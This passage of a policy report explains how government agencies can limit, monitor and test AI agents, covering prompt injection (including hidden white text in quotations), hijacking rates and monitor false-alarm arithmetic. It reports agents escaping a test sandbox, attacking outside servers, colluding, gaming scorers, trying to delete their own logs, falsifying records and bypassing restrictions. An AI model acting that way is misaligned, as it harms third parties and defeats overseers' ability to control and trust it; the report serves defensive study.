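Reviewers will miss some of an agent's errors, so an agency also has to limit what the agent can do without approval. Agencies already limit employees and ordinary programs by giving each an account with specific permissions. An agent can have an account too, but the usual ways of setting one up don't suit it.

### Why ordinary accounts fit agents badly

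An agency can give an employee somewhat more access than the job needs because it relies on training, judgment and the threat of dismissal to prevent abuse. A purchasing officer, for example, may be able to open every supplier's file. An ordinary program needs no judgment because it does the same thing every time. Payroll software reads the same tables each month, so an administrator can allow those tables and block everything else.

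An agent chooses its own steps, so it is hard to list in advance every permission it will need. Its judgment is less predictable than an experienced officer's, and the threat of dismissal does not deter it.

An AI agent works on someone else's behalf, so it is unclear whose permissions should apply. If it borrows a clerk's account, the log can't show whether the clerk or the agent made a change. If it has a powerful account of its own, people can use the agent to do things their own permissions don't allow. Security specialists call this second risk the confused deputy problem.

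*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other security agencies, gives the example of an organization whose agent installs software patches and has permission to write to files on every computer. A malicious employee outside the IT team asks it to install a patch and, "while you are at it", clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it to.

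Agents also read text that outsiders wrote, and some of that text may contain instructions meant for them.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack that puts instructions into text a model will read, so that the model follows the attacker instead of its user. An attacker can type the instructions into a chatbot, or hide them in an email, web page or file that an agent will open later. For example, a supplier could add white text on a white background to a quotation, telling the agency's AI purchasing agent to forward rival bids to an outside address. A person reading the quotation would see only the prices, but the agent would also read the hidden text.

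Prompt injection works because an agent's software generally combines the developer's instructions and the material for the task into one input. SQL injection exploits a similar weakness in databases, and programmers can largely prevent it by sending commands and data separately. Language models have no equally reliable way to keep the two apart.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for NIST, calls the hidden-text version "agent hijacking." CAISI's *Technical Blog* reports tests from January 2025 on an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking. The testers gave the agent ordinary office tasks in a simulated workspace and planted attacks in the data it had to read. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, developing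 them on some tasks and testing them on others. The strongest of these succeeded 81% of the time.

Repeating the attacks also made them more likely to succeed. CAISI tried to make the agent carry out five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25.

That model is long out of date, but the gap between 11% and 81% still matters to anyone who buys an agent. A test that uses only published attacks may mostly measure how well the vendor prepared for those attacks.

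Newer models resist hijacking much better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one scenario, attackers had to write a fake marketing email that made an assistant mark a message about a critical deadline as read and omit it from the user's summary.

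The researchers call their results an upper bound on the models' vulnerability to single-turn attacks. Entrants could see the conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, while a real attacker would usually have to guess. But the rates average experts' attempts with novices', and in most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent concealed it from the user. A skilled attacker who did not mind being noticed might do better than these averages suggest.

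Even the best result, 0.5%, is one successful attack in 200 attempts. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that entrants successfully attacked every model. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, though not the reverse. An attacker who doesn't know which model an agency uses can therefore practice on a resistant one.

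In July 2026, Anthropic published prompt injection results for Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts on a test by the security firm Gray Swan, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded in 129 scenarios in which the model operated a web browser. These are large improvements on 2025 results, although the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that developers may never fully solve prompt injection.

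A government test the same month also showed that a model that resists published attacks may not resist new ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. CAISI planted 31 public attacks in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none of them hijacked the model. It then used an automated system to develop new attacks for each model in the comparison. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than other open models, but fewer than the American closed models.

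An agency that uses a recent model and tests it well can expect most attacks to fail. The agency still needs to limit the AI agent's permissions so that the damage is tolerable when an attack succeeds.

### The Five Eyes guidance

Security agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The American agencies were CISA and the NSA. CISA can issue binding directives to civilian agencies, but when it announced this guidance on May 1, it described the contents as recommendations (CISA, 2026). An agency must follow them only if it has written them into its own policy or a contract.

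The NSA and its co-authors advise organizations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Staff at the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, have already gone further by building agents on GenAI.mil, a platform approved for sensitive unclassified data.

The guidance sorts the risks into five categories.

| Category | What can go wrong | Example |
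|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than it needs, or someone steals its identity | A calendar assistant can read everybody's meetings |
| Design and configuration | The organization sets the agent up insecurely | The software checks permissions at startup and never again |
| Behavior | The agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, or an attacker manipulates it | An agent told to keep a system running turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
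| Structural | A fault spreads between connected agents and tools | One agent invents a fact and the next treats it as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can work out what caused an action | Several agents contribute to a payment, each with its own partial log |

The categories overlap, and the behavior category combines problems that need different remedies. A clearer instruction might have saved the security updates but would do little against an attacker. Harm that starts with the model itself needs a different kind of monitoring.

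A hypothetical procurement agent that approves purchases and writes to suppliers illustrates privilege risks. To avoid delays, the organization gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contract files, and reviews that access only when it installs the agent. Over time, other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and can now use all the agent's permissions. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert. The logs look normal because every action carries the name of a trusted agent.

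The attacker can exploit the weakest tool connected to the agent instead of breaking into the financial system, and a security review might well have treated that tool as too minor to examine.

### Identity and short-lived credentials

The Five Eyes agencies recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic identity. The agent's software signs every request with its own secret key. Before acting on a request, a financial system checks the signature against a registry of approved agents and refuses any agent that isn't listed. If five agents shared one account, investigators could not tell which of them had changed a contract, and blocking one would stop all five.

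The request should also name the person the agent is working for. The financial system can then allow only what both the agent and that person may do. Suppose the procurement agent can approve purchases, but the junior buyer who gave it the task can only request them. The system would then reject the agent's approval, which prevents the confused deputy problem in this case.

Giving the minor tool a separate identity, with its own key, would also help. The financial system could then identify a request as coming from a scheduling tool, for example, and reject it. But a signature shows only which agent sent a request. An agent that follows instructions hidden in a quotation still signs with its genuine key, so the request looks valid.

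Short-lived credentials limit what a thief can do with them. A credential is anything a person or program presents to gain access, such as a password or a digital token. A permanent token left in a settings file works for anyone who copies it until somebody cancels it. The guidance recommends replacing such tokens with ones that expire when the job is complete.

When the procurement agent needs to amend contract 88, for example, its software would request permission from a central server. The server would check the agent's identity, the buyer's authority and the current rules, then issue a token that works only for that contract and expires after ten minutes. A token stolen an hour later would be useless. The organization in the scenario checked permissions only once, at installation, so it had no opportunity to notice later changes.

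An attacker who controls the agent can still request new tokens, so the server that issues them should limit how many it grants and alert someone if an agent that normally amends five contracts a day asks to amend 50. The server also becomes critical equipment, because the agent can't do privileged work while the server is down.

### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving an account only the access its task requires. For an agent, the software around the model has to enforce this limit. Hostile text may override an instruction such as "never approve more than $10,000," but a financial system set to reject larger approvals from the agent's account will do so whatever the model has read.

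The agency also has to consider permissions in combination. Reading confidential bids is a normal part of purchasing, and so is sending email to suppliers. An agent that can do both can send one supplier's bid to another.

The guidance suggests dividing work among agents with separate roles, called "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator". In procurement, for example, the reader would open quotations but could not send email or approve anything. The orchestrator would compare offers and plan the purchase. The actuator would place the order without ever seeing the suppliers' documents.

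This works only if the reader passes on very little, because a free-text summary could carry a hidden instruction to the actuator. The reader should fill in fixed fields, such as the supplier's number, the price and the delivery date, and the software should reject anything that doesn't fit. A hostile quotation could still cause the reader to enter the wrong price, but nothing entered in the price field could make the actuator send out rival bids.

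The Five Eyes agencies also recommend that agents be unable to change their own privileges, and that any authority one agent passes to another have an expiry time. Otherwise an agent with narrow permissions could widen them or use another agent's.

### Approval gates and rollback

An approval gate stops an action until a person agrees to it. The guidance recommends gates where an error would be serious, such as before an agent resets a system, sends data out of the network or deletes critical records. The people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. An agent that could classify its own actions might treat a large payment as routine, particularly if it had read a hidden instruction to do so.

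The payment system should enforce the approval requirement for the procurement agent by holding a payment until a person approves it from their own account. The approval screen should take its details from the payment request and the supplier register. If it showed only the agent's summary, a hijacked agent could describe a fraudulent payment as a normal one, much as the successful attacks in Gray Swan's competition stayed hidden from the user. The approval threshold should also apply to the daily total, because an agent that needs approval only for payments above $10,000 could otherwise make ten payments of $9,000 without it.

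An agency needs rollback, the ability to return to an earlier state, both for the data an agent has changed and for the agent itself, so that staff can restore the previous version if a new one behaves badly. When the procurement agent amends a contract, the system would first save the old text and record which agent is making the change. A supervisor who found a problem at noon could then reverse everything that agent had done since ten o'clock. The software would need to flag contracts that people had edited in the meantime, or the reversal would erase their work too.

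AI agents cannot undo some of their actions. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a news report about an AI assistant that changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and could not reverse the removal. The harm was small, but an agent could do the same to people waiting for housing or surgery.

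An agency can sometimes make an irreversible action reversible by delaying it. If outgoing emails wait 15 minutes and payments go out the next morning, staff have time to cancel them. The table below applies these ideas to the procurement agent.

| Action | Can staff reverse it? | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|
| Compare quotations | Yes | The agent works alone, with access to that purchase only |
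| Amend a draft contract | Yes | The agent works alone, and the system keeps every version |
| Email a supplier | Only before it is sent | Known addresses only, a short delay, and approval for attachments |
| Pay an invoice that matches an order | Sometimes | Limits per payment and per day, with payment the next morning |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Not reliably, once money has moved | A person approves after phoning a number already on file |
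| Delete a log | No | The agent has no permission to do this |

With these controls, the attacker in the scenario could still corrupt a comparison of quotations or spoil some draft contracts. Redirecting a large payment would require deceiving a person as well, and staff could reverse most of the other damage.

The guidance ends by advising organizations that, until security practices and standards mature, they should assume agents "may behave unexpectedly" and put resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency. This is unusually cautious advice about a product that many agencies are buying to become more efficient.

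### NIST's unfinished standards

The guidance lists more than 100 recommended practices but gives agencies no order in which to adopt them. NIST's control overlays could turn such advice into controls an assessor can check. For example, an overlay for agents could specify whether each agent must have its own identity and what evidence would prove that it does.

In October 2026, NIST still listed the overlays for single agents and for groups of agents as "proposed use cases". It now calls them overlays for "SI Agent Systems", following the White House's September renaming order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The new name does not mean the controls are for a more powerful kind of system, and NIST's older documents keep the old wording.

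Most controls for a single agent concern what it may do to files and accounts. When several agents work together, an agency also has to decide how far one may rely on another's output, which is a good reason to treat groups of agents separately. In the procurement scenario, the other agents relied on the compromised agent's work without any rule for when to check it.

NIST has a project on agent identity and a broader AI Agent Standards Initiative. Common standards will matter most when agents from different organizations deal with each other. For example, an agency's financial system can verify a supplier's agent only if the system recognizes the agent's credential.

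An agency can secure its own agents without waiting for NIST. The Five Eyes agencies advise managing agents within existing security frameworks, and most of the tools they recommend are already widely used. These include public key infrastructure, which lets computers verify each other's identities, and OAuth, a common method for giving software limited access to an account. But government agencies lack an agreed minimum standard, so two of them could authorize the same agent with very different permissions.

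### Do tight permissions defeat the purpose?

An agent is useful partly because it can decide for itself how to complete a task. If staff have to specify every file it may open and approve every step, they may end up with a slow, expensive version of an ordinary program. The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, argues that many government agencies could gain "enormous value" from agents but fail to use them because their culture is risk-averse and they fear security problems. It also quotes CAISI as saying that such security concerns "hinder adoption today".

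Delay harms a supplier who waits three months for payment, even if nobody has hacked anything. But approval gates need not remove most of the benefit of using an agent. Suppose an office handles 300 purchases a day, and a person spends half an hour on each one reading the quotations, checking the supplier and drafting the order. That is 150 hours of work. If an agent does it and a person spends two minutes approving each order, the approvals take ten hours and the office still saves 140. This saving depends on two minutes being long enough to notice a bad order, which the office would have to test.

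Human approval works less well when seconds matter. An agent that defends a network may need to disconnect an infected computer before the infection spreads, and waiting for a person would make it nearly useless. The agency can instead let the agent take only reversible actions on its own. For example, it could disconnect computers but not erase them, since staff can reconnect a healthy computer in a few minutes. The agent would still need a limit on how many computers it could disconnect at once.

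The objection is more convincing against the advice to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that advice would rule out most government office work. A better test would consider how much sensitive information the agent can reach, whether it can send any of it outside the agency, and whether staff can undo what it does. Reversibility alone is not enough, because nobody can undo a leak. An agent that sorts confidential applications but has no way to send them anywhere is probably a reasonable risk.

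The America First Policy Institute still lists agent hijacking and misbehavior as major security challenges, and wants government and industry to work on them together. Its complaint conflicts less with the Five Eyes agencies' guidance than it first appears to, because the guidance also recommends phased deployment, in which an agent starts with little access and is given more as evidence accumulates.

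Phased deployment helps when it is hard to know in advance what access an agent will need. The office could begin with read-only access and record every request the software refuses. If the procurement agent requested the supplier register 40 times in a month, each time for a good reason, the office could add permission to read it. Permissions may only ever grow, however, because staff notice when an agent lacks access but rarely notice when it has too much. Each added permission should therefore expire after a few months unless someone can show that the agent still uses it.

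## Monitoring for misbehavior by the model

Even an agent with narrow permissions can do harm within them, so an agency also needs to monitor what the agent does. Monitoring is hard because the same damage in a case file can have four different causes.

### Four causes of one wrong payment

Suppose the benefits office's agent changes a claimant's bank details, and the next payment goes to the wrong account.

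| Cause | What happened | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The agent misread a 7 as a 1 on a scanned form | Clearer scans, or a check of the number with the bank |
| Misuse by a person | A clerk told the agent to enter a cousin's account | Discipline, and a second approval for account changes |
| Takeover by an attacker | Hidden text in a letter told the agent to enter a thief's account | Block the letter and limit what the agent can change |
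| Misbehavior | The agent couldn't read the number, entered one from an old file and noted that the claimant had confirmed it | A different model, or a way for the agent to report that it is stuck |

In each case, the log shows an approved agent using a valid login to make a permitted change. Ordinary security monitoring looks mainly for signs of an intruder, such as a login from an unfamiliar place or data leaving the network. The clerk and the thief may leave traces, such as several payments redirected to one account. The misbehaving agent contacts nobody and leaves a reassuring note in the file. Staff could catch it by comparing the note with the office's phone records, but security software seldom does this.

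Security monitoring is better at catching misbehavior that resembles a break-in. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) accidentally gave a model a security test that was impossible to solve. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the model tried to reach the institute's own systems by running code on an outside service. The attempt failed and set off a security alert.

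Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, or worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token. Some of the cases involved American federal, state and local government websites. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency and described the effects as minimal.

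The line between error and misbehavior is often unclear. When AISI asked models about actions it had classed as cheating, the models called the actions wrong less than half the time and often described them as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. An agency can't determine what a model meant, but it can instead check whether the agent broke a clearly set limit.

### The Hugging Face incident

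In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the test, called ExploitGym, in an isolated environment with some of the usual safeguards off to measure the models' full abilities. The models escaped the environment and, between July 11 and July 13, ran code on 41 production servers at Hugging Face, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August.

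OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to a research model the company never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, whose model family reached agencies a few weeks later, also took part.

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, sent two employees and a contractor to OpenAI's offices for six days to study the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. They also researched how to edit or delete the transcripts of their own work, so agencies have good reason to keep logs where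 agents can't access them.

Many of the agents were stuck. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198. An AI agent at a government agency can get stuck similarly when a claimant's file lacks a document. If it must finish every case and cannot report a failure, it can finish that case only by improper means.

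Some agents refused to take part, and one called the hacking "clearly unethical". A different agent paused because the attack seemed unauthorized, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". An agency that runs agents in groups should therefore make sure only a person's account can give approval.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Hugging Face went to the police without knowing who was responsible, as Booth recounts in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026). When it disclosed the attack on July 16, it knew that an autonomous agent system had carried it out but not which model the system used, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

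OpenAI had seen warning signs for weeks. In late May, an internal team observed an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool flagged unusual scanning inside the research network. OpenAI reports that responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. After the agents caused an outage on July 4, the company closed the routes it had found and resumed testing on July 7. The alert that exposed the attack came on July 19, eight days after agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers. It concerned activity on OpenAI's own network, and investigators connected it to the Hugging Face attack the next day.

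The alert of June 27 was correct, and staff found the right test. They may have discounted the alert because a hacking test is supposed to produce suspicious activity. An agency could easily make the same mistake. If an agent opens 400 files in an hour, a reviewer who knows the office has a backlog may assume the agent is working through it.

OpenAI also had software that reads a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, and raises alerts, but it was not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate is probably generous, because the company has since used the incident to improve its monitoring for this type of behavior.

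OpenAI also found that a model's tendency to attack the surrounding systems during the test could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with the standard instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. That is reassuring for an agency that uses ChatGPT as sold, but an agency that builds its own agent on the API can't count on the same reduction, because it supplies its own instructions and software.

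OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or testing. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The incident also led Anthropic to check its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three outside organizations. Two of them did not know until Anthropic told them, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026). These cases were closer to error than to misbehavior, because Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner had left the access on.

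### How often agents cheat

Most measurements of misbehavior concern reward hacking, in which an agent gets credit for a task by cheating, for example by marking an address "verified" without checking it.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Gray Swan runs each of 20 models through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, repeating each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one example, an agent that had to free up space on shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

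| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%, so an agency shouldn't use these figures to choose between the top few models. But the gap between 4% and 60% is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, which is a possible conflict of interest.

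These rates won't carry over directly to office work, where an agent may have fewer opportunities to cheat. But the ranking matters to the Defense Department because its GenAI.mil portal offers models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and those companies' models include both the best and the worst in the test. The portal may run different versions.

Instructions that forbid cheating can reduce it without eliminating it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 security tasks. With no special instruction, the models cheated about 33% of the time. A strict prompt that listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheaters would fail lowered the rate to 8.5%. But eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and the prompt made four models cheat more. The cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers towards probing the systems around the test, which would be worse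 inside a government network.

Measured rates of cheating also depend on who reviews the data. Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1% of successful attempts without special instructions, while NIST had earlier found it in 0.3% of its logs from Cybench, a set of security tasks. The two figures use different denominators, and NIST reviewed older data. NIST had people confirm each case of successful cheating it reported but warned that its detection tool could have missed others.

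### Cheating that spreads between agents

Tests of single agents may understate misbehavior for an agency that runs many agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. An honest agent could either submit correct code and fail or report the fault.

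In the main experiments, which used one OpenAI model, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Among agents that saw a shared record of the system accepting a teammate's cheat, 94% also cheated.

Catching a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat. In another, a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. Other agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to get past the test.

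Warnings from honest agents worked better when they came early. A single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did after one warning, and only 2 did after two warnings. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

More reassuringly, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Cheating did carry over to a new problem within the same conversation, where 70% of exposed agents cheated again, against 32% of the others. But when a new agent took over with only written notes, the difference nearly disappeared. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem, so it is uncertain how readily cheating would spread through casework.

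If the misbehavior spreads, the benefits office should move the false note about the claimant's bank account out of the agents' view, keep a copy in the protected log for investigators, and restart any agent that has read the note. Correcting the note is not enough, because other agents that read the case file may learn from the false version even if it is labeled "rejected".

### What 200,000 tasks a day would mean for reviewers

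A monitor, whether a person or a program, has to find rare bad actions among many ordinary ones. The figures in the example below are illustrative.

Suppose a large department's agents complete 200,000 tasks a day, and 1 in 1,000 goes wrong. That makes 200 bad tasks and 199,800 good ones. An automated monitor catches 80% of the bad tasks and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones.

- True alerts: 200 × 0.80 = 160
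- False alerts: 199,800 × 0.01 = 1,998
- Share of alerts that are real: 160 ÷ (160 + 1,998) = 7%

If a person needs ten minutes to check an alert, the 2,158 alerts would take 360 hours a day, the work of about 45 full-time reviewers. Each reviewer would check 48 alerts a day, of which three or four would be real. The monitor would also miss 40 bad tasks a day, however careful the reviewers were.

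It is not unreasonable to assume that monitors catch 80% of a model's bad actions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed how four AI companies oversee the agents they use internally. The companies' monitors caught more than 80% of bad actions in artificial scenarios, according to URIBurner's summary of the report, *Frontier Risk Report* (2026). They could perform worse on real work.

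The table below changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | True alerts | False alerts | Share real | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 1,998 | 7% | 45 |
| The monitor catches 95% of bad tasks | 190 | 1,998 | 9% | 46 |
| Only 1 task in 10,000 goes wrong | 16 | 2,000 | 0.8% | 42 |
| The monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of good tasks | 160 | 200 | 44% | 7.5 |
| A second program rechecks every alert | 144 | 200 | 42% | 7 |
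| The monitor covers only the riskiest tenth of tasks | 16 | 200 | 7% | 4.5 |

Nearly all alerts come from tasks in which the model did not misbehave, so lowering the false alarm rate affects the review workload far more than raising the catch rate, which barely changes it. A vendor that advertises only its catch rate omits the false alarm rate, which determines how many people the agency must hire.

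If safer agents make bad tasks ten times rarer, the department still needs almost as many reviewers as before, and fewer than 1 in 100 of their alerts is real. Reviewers who see so many false alarms will probably start to dismiss every alert. The department would have to make its monitor more selective as its agents improved.

The second program in the table passes on 90% of the real alerts and removes 90% of the false ones. It reduces the number of reviewers needed by 38 but misses another 16 bad tasks a day. These figures assume it makes different mistakes from the first program. If both programs run on similar models, a plausible but false note may get past both.

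Monitoring only the riskiest tenth of tasks is the cheapest option, but it leaves the other 180,000 unmonitored. That may be acceptable if staff can roll back every change made in those tasks.

Real misbehavior can be rarer still. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and identified four tests in which its models had reached the open internet, as Stan reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026). At that rate, a monitor that wrongly flagged only one transcript in a million would produce about 120 false alerts for each real one. Such a search is worthwhile when investigators know what they are looking for, but an agency could not run it every day for every type of misbehavior.

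The catch rate may also change, though the example treats it as fixed. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning depends on the model writing down what it is doing, and AISI found that models often did not mention their cheating in that reasoning. In December 2026, AISI reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

### Who should do the monitoring

The vendor, the agency and an outside evaluator each see a different part of what an agent does.

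| | What it can see | Main weakness | On a classified network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Patterns across customers, and often the model's full reasoning | It is judging its own product | Sees little or nothing unless its cleared staff work there |
| Agency | The task, the files and what staff authorized | Few reviewers, and sometimes no access to the reasoning | Often the only one watching |
| Third party | Whatever the other two agree to show | Limited time, scope and freedom to publish | Needs clearances and an invitation |

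Vendors know their models best and have the most computing power for monitoring, but their coverage can lapse. OpenAI's reasoning monitors were not running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an 11-month gap in Anthropic's safeguards. An agency could ask in its contract for prompt notice whenever monitoring of its own service stops.

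Vendors also tend to monitor customers more than they monitor the model. In September, Anthropic introduced a system that monitors for misuse without retaining customers' data, as Kovacs reports in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (2026). This partly resolves the conflict between privacy and abuse detection. But software that looks for harmful requests could miss a model that falsifies a record in response to a harmless request.

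The agency is best placed to notice misbehavior by the model because it knows what task the agent was given, such as changing an address, and can compare the agent's notes with the agency's records. Its main disadvantage is that it may not see the model's reasoning. AISI, a specialist government institute, lacked full access to the reasoning of two OpenAI models it studied, and an ordinary benefits office would probably get less access.

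Outside evaluators can test a vendor's assurances, within limits. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misbehavior as of July 2026. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, not because of Anthropic's training or safeguards. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

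Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An agency that relied on the public version would therefore have overrated the monitoring. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

Anthropic was less open the following month. METR had much closer access for a study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping competitors, which is a legitimate concern, but readers have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI chose which dates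 METR would examine and left out the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems.

On a classified network, the agency may be the only one monitoring the AI agents, so it should get more help. A team with the right clearances from another agency could review a sample of the AI agents' work each month, and the vendor could supply monitoring software for the agency to run itself.

For unclassified work, an agency should have the vendor run automated monitoring of the model's reasoning, and should check results against its own records. An outsider should occasionally plant bad actions to test whether each method detects them.

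### Testing before deployment

Monitoring detects misbehavior only once an agent is operating, though testing can find some of it earlier. The June 2026 executive order on 30-day previews gives the government one opportunity for such testing, but a developer that is behind schedule or wants to hide an awkward result could decline to take part.

A preview before release could let agencies test a model's behavior, which FedRAMP did not require before the GPT-5.6 models reached them. It would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the main model behind that attack was never meant for release.

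CAISI, NIST's testing group, would be well suited to this work. It already tests agents for hijacking, and NIST has begun searching transcripts for cheating.

Cheating makes such tests harder to interpret, because a model that cheats may appear more capable than it is. AISI notes that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI checks transcripts by hand before publishing, and 30 days leaves little time for this.

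An agency would still need a trial in its own office. The benefits office could give the agent a few cases that are impossible to complete and see whether it says so. It could also include a shortcut, such as a "verified" box that the agent can tick without calling anyone. In another test, it could run several agents together with one bad example in their shared notes.

A short trial cannot rule out rare misbehavior. If an agent misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, a trial of 100 tasks has a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. The office would need about 3,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. It can run that many on copies of closed files, but someone has to check the results carefully enough to recognize any that are false.

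### What agencies must monitor and report

No public, government-wide U.S. rule appears to require agencies to monitor their models for misbehavior as such or to report it, though several rules cover part of the problem.

OMB's memo on AI use requires agencies to monitor high-impact AI. That would cover the benefits agent, but not an assistant with less serious tasks or a model in a national security system. The logging rules would preserve much of the evidence of misbehavior, but they don't require anyone to look for it. GSA's contract clause requires contractors to report material violations of the clause, but a model can misbehave without its vendor violating the clause.

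Incident reporting comes closest to covering misbehavior by the model, because a violation of an agency's acceptable use policy counts as an incident. But most of these policies were written for people. If a benefits office's policy says only that "employees must not falsify records," it is doubtful whether a false note written by an AI agent violates it.

An agency's own policy could forbid AI agents to falsify records, bypass restrictions or go beyond an assigned task, and name the official who must act when one does. Serious cases would then enter the existing reporting system. The policy would need a threshold for reporting, because reporting every doubtful note would make the important cases hard to find.

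Someone also has to compare reports across agencies, because if one model falsifies notes at three of them, each may treat its own case as a local fault. METR wants AI companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR has already documented 44 cases at major developers. There is no obvious reason to hold government agencies to a lower standard, and CISA, which already collects reports of their security incidents, could add a category for model misbehavior.

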